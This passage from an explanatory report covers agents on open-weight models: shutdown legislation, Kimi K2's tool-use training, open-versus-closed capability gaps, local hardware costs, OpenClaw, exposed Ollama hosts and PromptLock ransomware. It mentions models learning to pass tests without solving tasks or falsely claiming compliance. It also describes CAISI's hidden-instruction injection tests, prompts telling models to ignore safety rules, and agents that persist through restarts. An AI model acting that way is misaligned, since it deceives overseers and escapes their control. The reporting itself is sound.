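*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a response to the Fable and Hugging Face cases, but the bill's emergency power does not clearly cover either one. The Amazon report described a way around Fable's safeguards, but no deaths, major damage or loss of control, so it probably would not have justified an order. The Hugging Face attack looks more like a loss of control, but it began during a test, and the bill excludes incidents within "red-teaming or other structured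 testing". Lawyers could argue over whether the agents were still inside a test once they had broken into other companies' systems.

The bill's effect on open-weight models depends on who runs or publishes them:

- *A company that publishes weights and also sells hosted access* would have to be able to shut down its own service if it met the thresholds. The text does not say whether it would also have to stop downloaded copies. It could not do so, and a rule that demanded this would amount to a strong reason not to publish.
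- *A company that only publishes weights* would probably escape the duty, because a download is not clearly a hosted service or a similar mechanism.
- *An inference host* could fall under the duty even if another company trained the model, but only if it earned enough from that model.
- *A person who runs downloaded weights privately* would not be covered, because that person does not offer the model to anyone else.

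The Secretary would have to update the definitions every year and consider how companies make their weights available, so a later rule could bring more publishers under the duty.

California's legislature had already passed a shutdown requirement in 2024, in a bill called SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The bill covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million, as well as some modified versions of them. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". The final text defined this as stopping the model's training and stopping the operation of any copies and modified versions that the developer controlled.

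SB 1047's shutdown duty therefore did not cover downloaded copies in other people's hands. Legislators amended the bill to make this clear after supporters of open models objected that no developer can switch off a copy on a stranger's computer. Unlike the House bill, SB 1047 had no revenue threshold and could apply to developers without a hosted service, so a developer that only published weights would still have needed a way to stop its own training and its own copies.

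SB 1047 would also have required companies that rent out large computing clusters to be able to shut down the resources a customer was using to train or operate models. This could have stopped a model from any source, but the requirement applied only to customers with enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill. An agent's owner who rented a server to run a downloaded model would normally need far less.

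## Can open-weight models do the work of long-running agents?

Open-weight models can already do much of the work that people give to agents, but they fail more often than the best closed models on long, difficult tasks. The owner of the email agent described earlier could easily switch it to an open model, but the switch would be worthwhile only if the new model could choose the right tools, fill in its requests correctly and keep doing so for weeks with little supervision.

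### What training for tool use adds

A chat model learns to produce answers for a person, who can ignore a wrong or unclear answer or ask again. An agent's output goes instead to a program called a harness. If the model requests a tool that does not exist, or leaves out a required detail, the harness receives an error. If it requests the right tool with the wrong customer's name, the harness may send the wrong invoice.

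Developers therefore train a model to use tools after it has learned from ordinary text. The model practises in an environment, a set of real or simulated tools. It also learns from trajectories, which are records of whole attempts at a task, including every tool request and result. Developers also need a way to tell which attempts succeeded.

Real environments are expensive to build, and records of real work often contain private information, so developers generate most of this material with other models. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026), a paper on training small agent models, finds from the technical reports on Qwen3, LongCat, Kimi K2, DeepSeek V3.2 and MiniMax M2 that their reinforcement learning for agents centered on synthetic data. None of their developers released the data or described in detail how they made it. That makes the training hard for other researchers to repeat, but anyone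 who downloads the weights gets the resulting skills.

### How Moonshot trained Kimi K2

Moonshot published Kimi K2 in July 2025 and described its training in the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025). The model has over one trillion parameters, the learned numbers that make up its weights. It first learned from 15.5 trillion tokens of text. Moonshot trained it on passages of up to 4,096 tokens, then up to 32,000, and finally extended its context limit, the most text it can process at once, to 128,000 tokens. Agents need a high limit because their task histories grow long.

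The training in tool use then went through these steps:

1. *Collecting tools.* Moonshot took descriptions of more than 3,000 real tools from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It generated over 20,000 more by starting from broad fields, such as financial trading and robot control, and dividing them into narrower uses.
2. *Creating agents and tasks.* Moonshot generated thousands of agents, each with its own instructions and selection of tools. Every task came with a rubric, a list of criteria for judging whether an attempt succeeded.
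3. *Generating attempts.* One model played the user, with a particular personality and way of writing. A simulator played the tools. It kept track of what each action had changed, and it sometimes returned a partial failure on purpose.
4. *Filtering.* Another model judged each attempt against the rubric, and Moonshot kept only the attempts that passed.
5. *Imitation.* Kimi K2 learned to reproduce the successful attempts, a method called supervised fine-tuning.

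For example, a simulated customer might ask for an invoice but misspell the company's name, so the simulated search tool finds nothing. In one attempt, the model searches again by email address, finds the invoice and sends it. In another, it makes up an invoice number. The judge should keep the first attempt and discard the second, so Kimi K2 would train on an example of recovering from a failed search.

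Imitation can teach a model only what the recorded attempts contain. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, and training makes the choices that led to success more likely. For software tasks, Moonshot collected problem reports and proposed code changes from GitHub, along with automated tests. The model works on the code in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and a program then runs the tests. If the code fails, the attempt fails, even if the model's explanation is convincing. Moonshot's system could run more than 10,000 of these sandboxes at once.

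This kind of check is hard to dispute, but a model may still learn to pass the tests without solving the problem. Moonshot worried about something similar in tasks with detailed written instructions, and added a check for outputs that falsely claimed to have followed the instructions.

A program cannot check the quality of much office work, such as a reply to an angry customer. For these tasks, Kimi K2 compares pairs of its own outputs against written criteria, and Moonshot keeps adjusting the model's judgement using results from tasks that a program can check. An email agent built on Kimi K2 would therefore depend partly on skills that only a model had graded.

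The simulated tools are another weakness, because real tools may behave differently. Moonshot acknowledges this and used real sandboxes where accuracy mattered most, particularly for programming. The model might therefore be more dependable with code than with an unfamiliar booking system.

Later work tries to make the practice material more reliable. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a paper on a different family of open models, describes software that builds a working set of tools from only the name of a field, such as flight booking, then maps which tools depend on others. For instance, a cancellation tool might need a booking number that only the search tool can supply. The software creates each task by following a path through this map, so it can't produce a task that calls for a missing tool.

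Other training focuses on mistakes. The method in *Controllable and Verifiable Tool-Use Data Synthesis for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts with a request whose correct tool call is already known, then makes it harder by adding irrelevant tools, wording the request vaguely or having a tool return a wrong result. Because the correct call stays the same, a program or a judging model can still score the attempt.

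### Open models since Kimi K2

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The table gives ECI scores for some of the main open models up to May 2026, with two closed models for comparison. The index covers general ability, not only work with tools.

| Model | Developer | Release | Access | ECI |
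|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, July version | Alibaba | 25 July 2025 | Open weights | 145.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | 5 August 2025 | Open weights | 140.8 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | API only | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2, September version | Moonshot | 5 September 2025 | Open weights, restricted use | 141.2 |
| GLM-4.6 | Z.AI | 30 September 2025 | Open weights | 141.4 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | 6 November 2025 | Open weights, restricted use | 145.6 |
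| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | 1 December 2025 | Open weights | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | 27 January 2026 | Open weights | 148.2 |
| GLM-5 | Z.AI | 11 February 2026 | Open weights | 146.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | 20 April 2026 | Open weights | 151.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 23 April 2026 | API only | 158.2 |

Small differences in the table mean little, because each score has a margin of error of several points. The longer trend is clearer: Kimi K2.6 scored about ten points higher than the version of Kimi K2 that Moonshot had released less than eight months earlier. The 2025 scores are therefore a poor guide to what open models can do now. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. That model was the most capable Chinese model at its release, but within six months Moonshot had released two models with higher scores.

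Developers also began to design models for agents that work together. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) introduces Agent Swarm, a system that divides a complex task into parts and works on them at the same time. Most of the agents in the two-week *Agents of Chaos* experiment used Kimi K2.5.

The newest open models are much larger. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and later published its weights under what TechInformed calls a custom licence. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model has 2.8 trillion parameters and accepts up to a million tokens at once. Weights that size will not fit on an ordinary office computer, so an agent's owner may be unable to run the model even if they are free to download it.

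Moonshot concedes that K3 trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in overall performance. But Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that K3 beat both in tests of front-end coding, the programming of what users see on a website. The evaluator Arena, which ran those tests, also ranked K3 above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 for text.

Industry analysts Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, the open model that drew worldwide attention in January 2025. But they consider K3 and Z.AI's GLM-5.3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that brought Anthropic most of its growth. "Nobody" is probably an exaggeration, but the comparison shows how quickly expectations rose.

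### How far open models trail closed ones

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models were on average four months behind the best models of any kind. It calculated this separately for each day from 1 January to 28 May:

1. Find the open model with the highest ECI score so far.
2. Go back through the models that once led the index, and find the most recent date when the leader was not clearly better than this open model.
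3. Count the days since that date.

Epoch tested whether a leader was "clearly better" by recalculating the scores many times with different random samples of the benchmark results. The open model counted as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of these samples. This rule is generous to open models, and the average lag would have been six months if Epoch had required the open model to have the higher score outright.

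The choice of rule matters for Kimi K2.6. It scored 151.6, above GPT-5's 150.0 but below the 153.5 of Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025. It has not caught up with Gemini 3 Pro under the strict rule, but it may have under the generous one because the margins of error overlap.

Epoch measured the gap in points as well as months and found an average of 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. It lists two reasons why its estimate may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. Companies with closed models also do not always release their best ones, and Epoch cannot score a model without enough public results.

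*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), measured hacking ability. The strongest open model was GLM-5.2, which Z.AI had released in June. AISI gave it 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. It did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, closed models from four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model from nearly seven months earlier. AISI had found lags of six to ten months for open models from January to September 2025, so the gap on these tasks had narrowed.

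Other estimates use the same idea with different tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares models on mathematics, science, software and hacking. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI had applied a similar overall measure to DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) finds the earliest closed model that scored at least as high as a given open model on an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists newer results for hacking and for a test of whether models can follow IKEA furniture assembly from photographs.

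| What the test covers | Open model | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability, January to May 2026 | Best on each day | 4 months, or 6 under the strict rule | Epoch AI |
| General ability | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months | yaroslavvb |
| General ability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months | CAISI |
| General ability | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months | Digital Watch |
| Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months | AISI |
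| Long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Nearly 7 months | AISI |
| Hacking, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Furniture assembly, September 2026 | Open models in general | About 7 months | Epoch AI |

GLM-5.2's lag alone ranges from three to seven months depending on the test, so no single figure describes the gap. A change of a month or two between estimates may reflect the method rather than the models. Older estimates also vary. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 Epoch estimate of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Epoch's later average for January 2023 to October 2025 was three months, and part of the difference probably comes from how Epoch counted.

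Neither Epoch's estimate of four months nor AISI's of four to seven months measures how well an agent works over days or weeks, including whether it keeps accurate notes, resumes properly after a restart or stays within its budget. The ECI summarises benchmark scores, and AISI warns that its results don't measure abilities other than hacking. Both estimates also concern the best open models available, which may be too large for a particular owner to run.

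Measuring the lag in months can also make open models sound less useful than they are. An open model that is good enough to answer customers' email stays good enough when a better closed model comes out, so its distance from the leading model matters less. The lag matters more in hacking because defenders improve too. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards.

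### Why small error rates matter

A model that is nearly always right can still fail at most long tasks. Suppose a task has $n$ steps, the model gets each one right with probability $p$, and a single mistake ruins the whole task. If mistakes at different steps are independent, the chance of finishing is

$$P = p^n$$

A model that succeeds at each step 99 percent of the time has about a 13 percent chance of completing 200 steps ($0.99^{200}$). A model that succeeds 99.9 percent of the time has about an 82 percent chance. The second model makes a tenth as many mistakes, so it can go about ten times as far before its chance of success falls to one half (693 steps instead of 69). Two models that perform almost equally well on short tasks can therefore perform very differently on long ones.

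The formula assumes that the agent can never correct a mistake, but real agents often can. For example, when a program fails to run, the model can read the error message and fix the code. Suppose the model still makes a mistake at 1 percent of steps but repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes. Only 0.1 percent of steps then leave an uncorrected mistake, the same as if the model made a tenth as many mistakes and repaired none. The chance of completing 200 steps rises from 13 to 82 percent.

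A reliable test helps even more. If a program can check every step and the agent can retry once after a failure, both tries fail in only one of every 10,000 steps, provided the tries are independent. The agent then has about a 98 percent chance of finishing 200 steps. This is one reason agents do well at programming, where such tests are common.

In practice recovery has limits:

- *The agent may not notice the mistake.* An email to the wrong customer produces no error message.
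- *The action may be impossible to undo.* The agent cannot take back a payment or restore deleted files without a backup.
- *The second try may fail for the same reason as the first.* The same model with the same information often repeats its mistake, so the tries are not independent.
- *The mistake may end up in the agent's notes.* The harness would then send it to the model again at every later step.

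The formula can also underestimate agents that do many small jobs. Suppose the email agent handles 20 messages a day, takes five steps for each, gets 99 percent of steps right, and never corrects its mistakes. It has only a 13 percent chance of getting through two days without an error. But it would handle about 95 percent of the messages correctly. A wrong reply to one customer would not stop it from answering the next, so it could run for months despite being unreliable.

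Only certain mistakes would end a long-running agent, such as erasing its own memory or spending the money for its server. Suppose, hypothetically, that an agent takes 100 steps a day and makes such a mistake on one step in 10,000. It would have a 74 percent chance of lasting 30 days but only about a 3 percent chance of lasting a year. An agent's survival therefore depends heavily on rare, serious mistakes, which ordinary benchmarks hardly measure. An owner with a backup could undo many of these mistakes.

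### Independent tests on long tasks

The most detailed independent evidence comes from "The Last Ones", one of AISI's simulated attacks. An agent starts with access to a company network of about 20 machines and must complete 32 steps to finish the attack. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each run can use up to 100 million tokens, so the agent can keep trying after a command fails.

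AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on this network shortly before Moonshot published its weights. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives these results:

| Model | Average step reached, out of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | Not given |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 runs |
| Strongest closed US models | 28.5 | 6 or 7 of 10 runs for the best two |

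K3 got much further than GLM-5.2, which Z.AI had released only a month earlier, but the best closed models were several times as likely to finish. If the steps were independent and equally hard, one success in ten would correspond to about 93 percent reliability per step, and seven in ten to about 99 percent. These figures are rough, because the steps vary in difficulty and ten runs are too few for a precise estimate. AISI found that GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Since it had plenty of opportunity to try again, the cause was probably a lack of ability rather than bad luck.

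AISI cannot tell from these runs whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it cannot sustain a long plan. Only the second problem would matter much for an email agent. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so K3's one complete attack does not show that it could break into a well-protected company. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

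A lower price may partly make up for a lower success rate. AISI estimates that, at the developers' advertised prices, one run on the simulated network costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An operator could therefore make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts would help if failures were random and success was easy to recognise, but not much if DeepSeek got stuck at the same step every time.

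In PortBench, CAISI's test of long programming work, a model has to rewrite a command-line tool in another programming language. The score is the percentage of hidden tests that the new version passes. CAISI has not published the benchmark, so developers can't train their models to do well on it. GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro 44, against 61 for Opus 4.8 and 78 for GPT-5.5. On SWE-bench Verified, a public test of fixing problems in existing software, GLM-5.2 was only six points behind GPT-5.5.

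Z.AI had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Z.AI may have tuned the model to public tests, as Epoch suspects of open models generally. It may also be that rewriting a whole program is harder than fixing one problem, and that open models fall further behind as tasks get longer. In either case, an owner who chose GLM-5.2 for its public scores might be disappointed by how it handled a large job.

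CAISI ran these tests on weights it had downloaded to its own cloud servers, so the scores reflect what a well-equipped operator could get from the open models without any model provider. The tests leave out much of what can happen to an agent that nobody is watching, including attempts by strangers to take control of it.

CAISI tested this danger separately by placing hidden instructions in emails, calendar events and documents and checking whether agents followed them. None of the publicly known attacks worked on GLM-5.2. CAISI then used software that kept generating new attacks, and GLM-5.2 appeared to resist these for longer than other open models but not as long as the closed US models. An email agent reads messages from strangers, so an attacker can keep trying for as long as the agent runs. The attacker could also download the same weights and practise privately, where neither the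 agent's owner nor any provider would notice the failed attempts.

More recent open models can complete some demanding tasks at a modest cost. In October 2026, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release. The fixes were already public, which gave the model a strong hint about where to look.

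## What does it take to keep an agent running on one's own hardware?

The owner of the email agent could run it on a single computer, without a model provider, if the computer has enough memory to hold the model's weights. The software is free, but memory can be expensive. A small model fits on one good gaming graphics card, while the strongest open models need several servers.

### What a runtime does

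On the owner's machine, the runtime does what a provider's servers do for a hosted model:

1. It loads the weights from disk into memory, often in compressed form.
2. It receives a request from the harness and splits the text into tokens.
3. It runs the model, which produces its output one token at a time.
4. It puts any tool request in the output into the structure that the harness expects, and sends the result back.

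Four of the best-known runtimes date from 2023. The programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp in March, shortly after Meta shared its LLaMA model with researchers. It could run on a laptop without a separate graphics card. Ollama built on llama.cpp and made it easier to download and manage models. LM Studio offered similar functions in a graphical desktop application. In June, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, released vLLM to serve many users at once. It divides the model's working memory into small blocks, which wastes less space and allows more simultaneous requests. OpenClaw's *Local models*, a documentation page for the open-source harness, recommends LM Studio for beginners, Ollama for people who prefer typed commands, and vLLM for heavier use.

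Harnesses written for hosted models can use these runtimes because the runtimes copy a hosted API. Many harnesses already sent requests in OpenAI's format, so their owners can replace OpenAI's servers with a runtime that accepts that format just by giving the harness a new address and model name. OpenClaw's documentation includes a sample configuration with Claude Sonnet as the main model and a local model as the first fallback.

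The switch can go wrong because models mark their tool requests in different ways, and the runtime needs a matching parser, the code that recognises those requests. *ClawArena* (2026), a benchmark for agents whose information keeps changing, specifies parsers for each open-weight model it ran through vLLM. With the wrong parser, a tool request may reach the harness as ordinary text, and OpenClaw normally logs a warning instead of carrying out the request. The email agent could then write a correct request to send an invoice without the invoice being sent.

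Small models may also struggle with the long list of tools that a harness gives them. OpenClaw has an experimental setting that removes the browser, scheduler and messaging tools, which are the three bulkiest. The harness could then still wake the agent on a timer, but the model would lose some of the tools that make a long-running agent useful.

### How much memory the weights need

Developers often publish weights as 16-bit numbers. Quantisation stores them with fewer bits, so the model takes up less memory but becomes slightly less precise. A 4-bit number, for example, has 16 possible values. If the weights in one block range from −0.8 to 0.7, a program can mark off 16 levels spaced 0.1 apart and replace each weight with the nearest level, so 0.234 becomes 0.2. The program stores a 4-bit level number for each weight and stores the spacing only once for the whole block.

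The memory needed for the weights is

$$\text{bytes} = \frac{\text{parameters} \times \text{bits per parameter}}{8}$$

A model with 27 billion parameters therefore needs 54 gigabytes at 16 bits and 13.5 at 4 bits. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, needs 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits and 1.4 at 4 bits. The table shows the formula's results for several open models, with an example of hardware that could hold each 4-bit version.

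| Model | Parameters | Weights at 16 bits | Weights at 4 bits | Hardware for the 4-bit version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 4 billion | 8 GB | 2 GB | Graphics card with 6 to 8 GB |
| gpt-oss-20b | About 20 billion | 40 GB | 10 GB | Graphics card with 16 GB |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 27 billion | 54 GB | 13.5 GB | Graphics card with 24 GB |
| gpt-oss-120b | About 120 billion | 240 GB | 60 GB | Small desktop computer with 128 GB |
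| Kimi K2 | About 1 trillion | 2 TB | 500 GB | Two Mac Studios with 512 GB each |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5.6 TB | 1.4 TB | Two servers with eight large processors each |

Real files are somewhat larger than this. Q4_K_M, a common 4-bit format, keeps some weights at higher precision and also stores the spacings, so it averages nearly 5 bits per weight. At that average, the 27-billion-parameter model takes up about 17 gigabytes.

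The runtime also needs memory for the text, because it stores intermediate results for every token to avoid recalculating them. If these take 0.2 megabytes per token, 32,000 tokens need about 6.4 gigabytes and 200,000 need 40. A 17-gigabyte model with a 32,000-token history would just fit on a 24-gigabyte card, but a much longer history would not. Some newer models store less per token, so the same card can hold more text.

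An agent's instructions, tool descriptions and notes take up a lot of this space. NVIDIA, which makes many of these graphics cards, tells OpenClaw users in its guide *Install a local-first AI agent* to allow at least 32,000 tokens, and 64,000 or more if they have memory to spare. *ClawArena* allowed 204,800 tokens and ran its models on four professional graphics cards with 48 gigabytes of memory each.

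Memory also affects speed. To produce a token, the runtime has to read every weight the model uses for that token. If those weights take up 13.5 gigabytes, a card that reads 1,000 gigabytes a second can produce at most about 74 tokens a second, and a computer that reads 100 gigabytes a second at most about 7.

Some models avoid this limit by using only a few of their parameters for each token. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which NVIDIA recommends for its DGX Spark desktop computer, has 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token. The computer still has to hold all 35 billion in memory, which takes about 17.5 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter, but it reads only about 1.5 gigabytes for each token. The slower computer could then produce up to about 67 tokens a second.

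Compression can make an agent less safe as well as less capable. OpenClaw's documentation warns that small or heavily quantised models are easier to manipulate through instructions hidden in messages, and recommends the largest version the hardware can hold. No provider filters a local model's requests, so the model and harness have to resist such attacks alone. A compressed model may therefore be less safe than test results for the full-size version suggest.

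### What it costs

For comfortable use, OpenClaw's documentation recommends at least two Mac Studios with the most memory available, or a comparable set of graphics processors, at a cost of about $30,000 or more. It describes a single 24-gigabyte card as adequate only for lighter work, with longer delays. NVIDIA's guide, by contrast, suggests models even for cards with 6 to 8 gigabytes. NVIDIA has an interest in selling those cards, but the two recommendations may also be meant for different jobs. An agent that sorts a few emails handles far less text and needs far less skill than one that writes software all day.

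Kimi K3 at 4 bits is too large for the combined memory of two Mac Studios with 512 gigabytes each, the largest size Apple offered in 2025. It is also too large for a server with eight NVIDIA H200 processors, which have 141 gigabytes of memory each and 1,128 in total. An owner who wanted to run K3 would probably need two of these servers.

Renting hardware for a large model costs far more than for a small one. Prices vary and change quickly, but suppose, using round figures, that a 24-gigabyte graphics card rents for 50 cents an hour and an H200 for $3. Running a 27-billion-parameter model on one such card all month would cost about $360. Running K3 on 16 H200s would cost about $35,000, nearly a hundred times as much.

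Owning the small card may be cheaper if the agent runs for a long time. A card that draws 350 watts continuously uses about 250 kilowatt-hours a month, or about $38 of electricity at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. It would use less if the agent were idle most of the time.

Hosted access is often cheaper than buying hardware for a single agent. Qu and colleagues cite a report that MiniMax M2.5, an open-weight model, costs about one dollar an hour to run in some configurations. At that price, $30,000 would pay for almost three and a half years of continuous use. An owner would need another reason to buy the hardware, such as keeping customers' data private or ensuring that no provider can withdraw the model.

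Many agents can share one machine. The weights have to be in memory only once, and a runtime such as vLLM can answer several agents at the same time, though each needs its own working memory. A company or criminal group with a hundred agents could therefore divide the hardware cost among them. Whether an agent could earn enough to pay for its own hardware is a separate question.

### What OpenClaw adds

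A runtime only responds to requests, so an agent also needs a program that keeps sending them. OpenClaw is a free program that combines the functions a persistent agent needs. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger started it in November 2025 as a weekend project called WhatsApp Relay. *The lobster sheds its shell for the third time* (Padmanabhan, 2026) recounts that Steinberger later named it Clawd, a pun on Claude, and changed the name after Anthropic's lawyers asked him to reconsider. He settled on OpenClaw in January 2026.

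*Messaging* lets the owner and other people reach the agent through WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack and similar services, so the agent doesn't need its own website. One program, the Gateway, runs all the time to keep these connections open.

*Scheduled waking* lets the agent work when nobody has written to it. OpenClaw calls each scheduled turn a heartbeat. The model receives a checklist from a file. If nothing needs attention, it replies with a set phrase, which the harness discards. The checklist can give each task its own interval, such as reading the inbox every 30 minutes and the calendar every two hours. If no task is due, the harness does not call the model.

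*Stored memory* includes the time of each task's last run, so the agent does not lose its schedule when it restarts. The agent can also rewrite the checklist if its owner asks it to or its standing instructions allow it.

The computer's operating system monitors the Gateway and automatically restarts it after a crash. The Linux example in OpenClaw's *Gateway runbook* sets a five-second delay before the restart. On a Mac, the ordinary stop command does not permanently disable the Gateway, so the agent can start again when the computer reboots.

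These functions use tokens even when little is happening. According to OpenClaw's documentation, a heartbeat that includes the full conversation history can use about 100,000 tokens, or 4.8 million a day at one heartbeat every 30 minutes. Starting each heartbeat without the old conversation reduces this to between 2,000 and 5,000 tokens per heartbeat, or at most 240,000 a day. The owner pays for these tokens if the model is hosted, while a local model takes electricity and time to process them.

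An owner can also use a small local model for heartbeats and a stronger hosted model for everything else. This saves money, but if the harness stays on the small model after a heartbeat, a conversation that fits within the hosted model's limit may be too long for a local model that accepts only 32,000 tokens.

### How many owners use local models

By the end of January 2026, OpenClaw had more than 100,000 stars on GitHub, which users give to projects they like or want to follow. Adela (2026), in *Star History Monthly Feb 2026*, counted over 199,000 after ten weeks. Adela also reported that Steinberger was joining OpenAI and moving the project to an independent foundation that OpenAI would sponsor. China Innovation Watch's *OpenClaw’s China frenzy* (2026) reported more than 247,000 stars in March. Nearly 1,000 people attended an event in Shenzhen where Tencent Cloud engineers installed the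 program for them.

People often call OpenClaw local software, usually meaning that the harness runs on the user's own hardware. The model may still run on a provider's computers. No available figures show how many OpenClaw agents use a local model.

| What someone counted | Figure | Where the model runs |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub stars, March 2026 | Over 247,000 | Unknown; a star does not even show that someone installed the program |
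| OpenClaw users on Tencent Cloud's lightweight servers | Over 100,000 | Probably on another company's or Tencent's model servers |
| Chinese models' share of tokens on the router OpenRouter, late February 2026 | 61 percent | On a provider's computers |

The last two rows suggest that many owners rely on hosted models, since lightweight servers are poorly suited to running large models. OpenRouter's *Top AI Models Used by OpenClaw* ranks models by the tokens that OpenClaw agents use through OpenRouter, so it leaves out every agent with a local model.

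Many of the Chinese models on OpenRouter have open weights, but people still pay for hosted access. According to China Innovation Watch, Moonshot earned more from Kimi K2.5 in 20 days than from its whole business in 2025, although anyone could download the model. Its customers evidently found paying easier or cheaper than running the model themselves.

Guides for OpenClaw users present the same choice. Hugging Face's *Liberate your OpenClaw* recommends hosted open models as the quickest replacement for a closed one, and running a model locally with llama.cpp for people who want privacy, full control and no API bill. TechStackups' *Has Anyone Replaced Claude or GPT With a Local Model for Coding?* examined 416 comments in an online discussion among programmers and found that most of those who had tried local models did not consider them a full replacement for the best hosted ones in serious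 daily work. This is weak evidence about agents in general, because the commenters chose to take part and were discussing programming, where the strongest models have a large advantage.

### Ollama machines on the open internet

Internet scans provide better evidence that people run local models on a large scale. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but the owner can open it to the internet by changing one setting. Anyone who finds the machine can then send it requests, often without a password.

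*Silent Brothers* reports a survey of such machines by SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, and Censys, a company that scans the internet. They searched repeatedly over 293 days and recorded which models each host offered and what functions it advertised. They found 175,108 different hosts in 130 countries. China had a little over 30 percent of them, according to The Hacker News (2026).

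These hosts were not all online at once. More than a third appeared in the scans only once, while about 23,000 appeared more than 100 times and produced three quarters of all observations. The most relevant group for long-running agents is the around 5,000 capable hosts that were available 87 percent of the time on average.

Most hosts ran fairly small models, most commonly with 8 to 14 billion parameters, and 4-bit formats made up 72 percent of the quantised versions. This is consistent with the memory calculation, since most people choose models that fit on hardware they already have. The leading families were Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2, all much older than the models in recent tests of agents.

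SentinelLABS found that 48 percent of hosts advertised tool calling and interpreted this as a sign that their models could take actions. That figure probably overstates the number of agents, because a model that can request a tool still needs a harness to carry out the request, and the survey did not count how many hosts had one. At least 201 hosts used standard instructions that told the model to ignore its safety rules. This is clearer evidence of intent, but it covers only about one host in 900.

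*Ollama in the Wild* (2026) followed exposed hosts for 365 days and found 152,137 internet addresses, with rapid turnover. It concludes that exposed Ollama services run mainly in the cloud. But in the SentinelOne and Censys survey, 56 percent of hosts were on fixed telecom networks, which include home connections. Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers count hosts, because a home computer may appear briefly or return under a new address, while a cloud server stays visible for months. SentinelLABS found that the hosts that stayed online behaved more like cloud services.

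Agents can get inference without a paid provider or hardware of their own by sending requests to other people's exposed machines, whose owners pay for the electricity. SentinelLABS warns that criminals could use these machines to write spam or fraudulent messages in bulk. An agent that depended on one of them would lose its model when the owner closed the connection, but it could switch to another if its harness had a list of them.

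Owners also take on security work that a provider would otherwise do. In May 2026 the security firm Cyera disclosed a flaw that let strangers read an Ollama server's memory, including API keys and other users' conversations. NewMaxx (2026) reports that Cyera estimated about 300,000 servers were exposed to the internet. Ollama had released a fix in February but did not identify it as a security update in the release notes, so many owners may not have known to install it.

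Neither these estimates nor the surveys can show how many people run private agents. Many exposed hosts may not be running an agent, and scans would miss a careful owner's machine because it would not accept requests from strangers.

### PromptLock

The security company ESET (2025) announced on 27 August that it had discovered the first ransomware powered by AI, which it named PromptLock. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to unlock them. PromptLock used a local model to carry out its attack. The samples came from VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for antivirus programs to check.

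PromptLock contained instructions for a model in place of much of the usual attack code. It sent them through Ollama to gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's small open-weight model. The model wrote short programs to search the victim's files, copy selected data and encrypt it, which PromptLock then ran. ESET found no sign that anyone had used PromptLock in a real attack and thought it was probably a demonstration or unfinished work.

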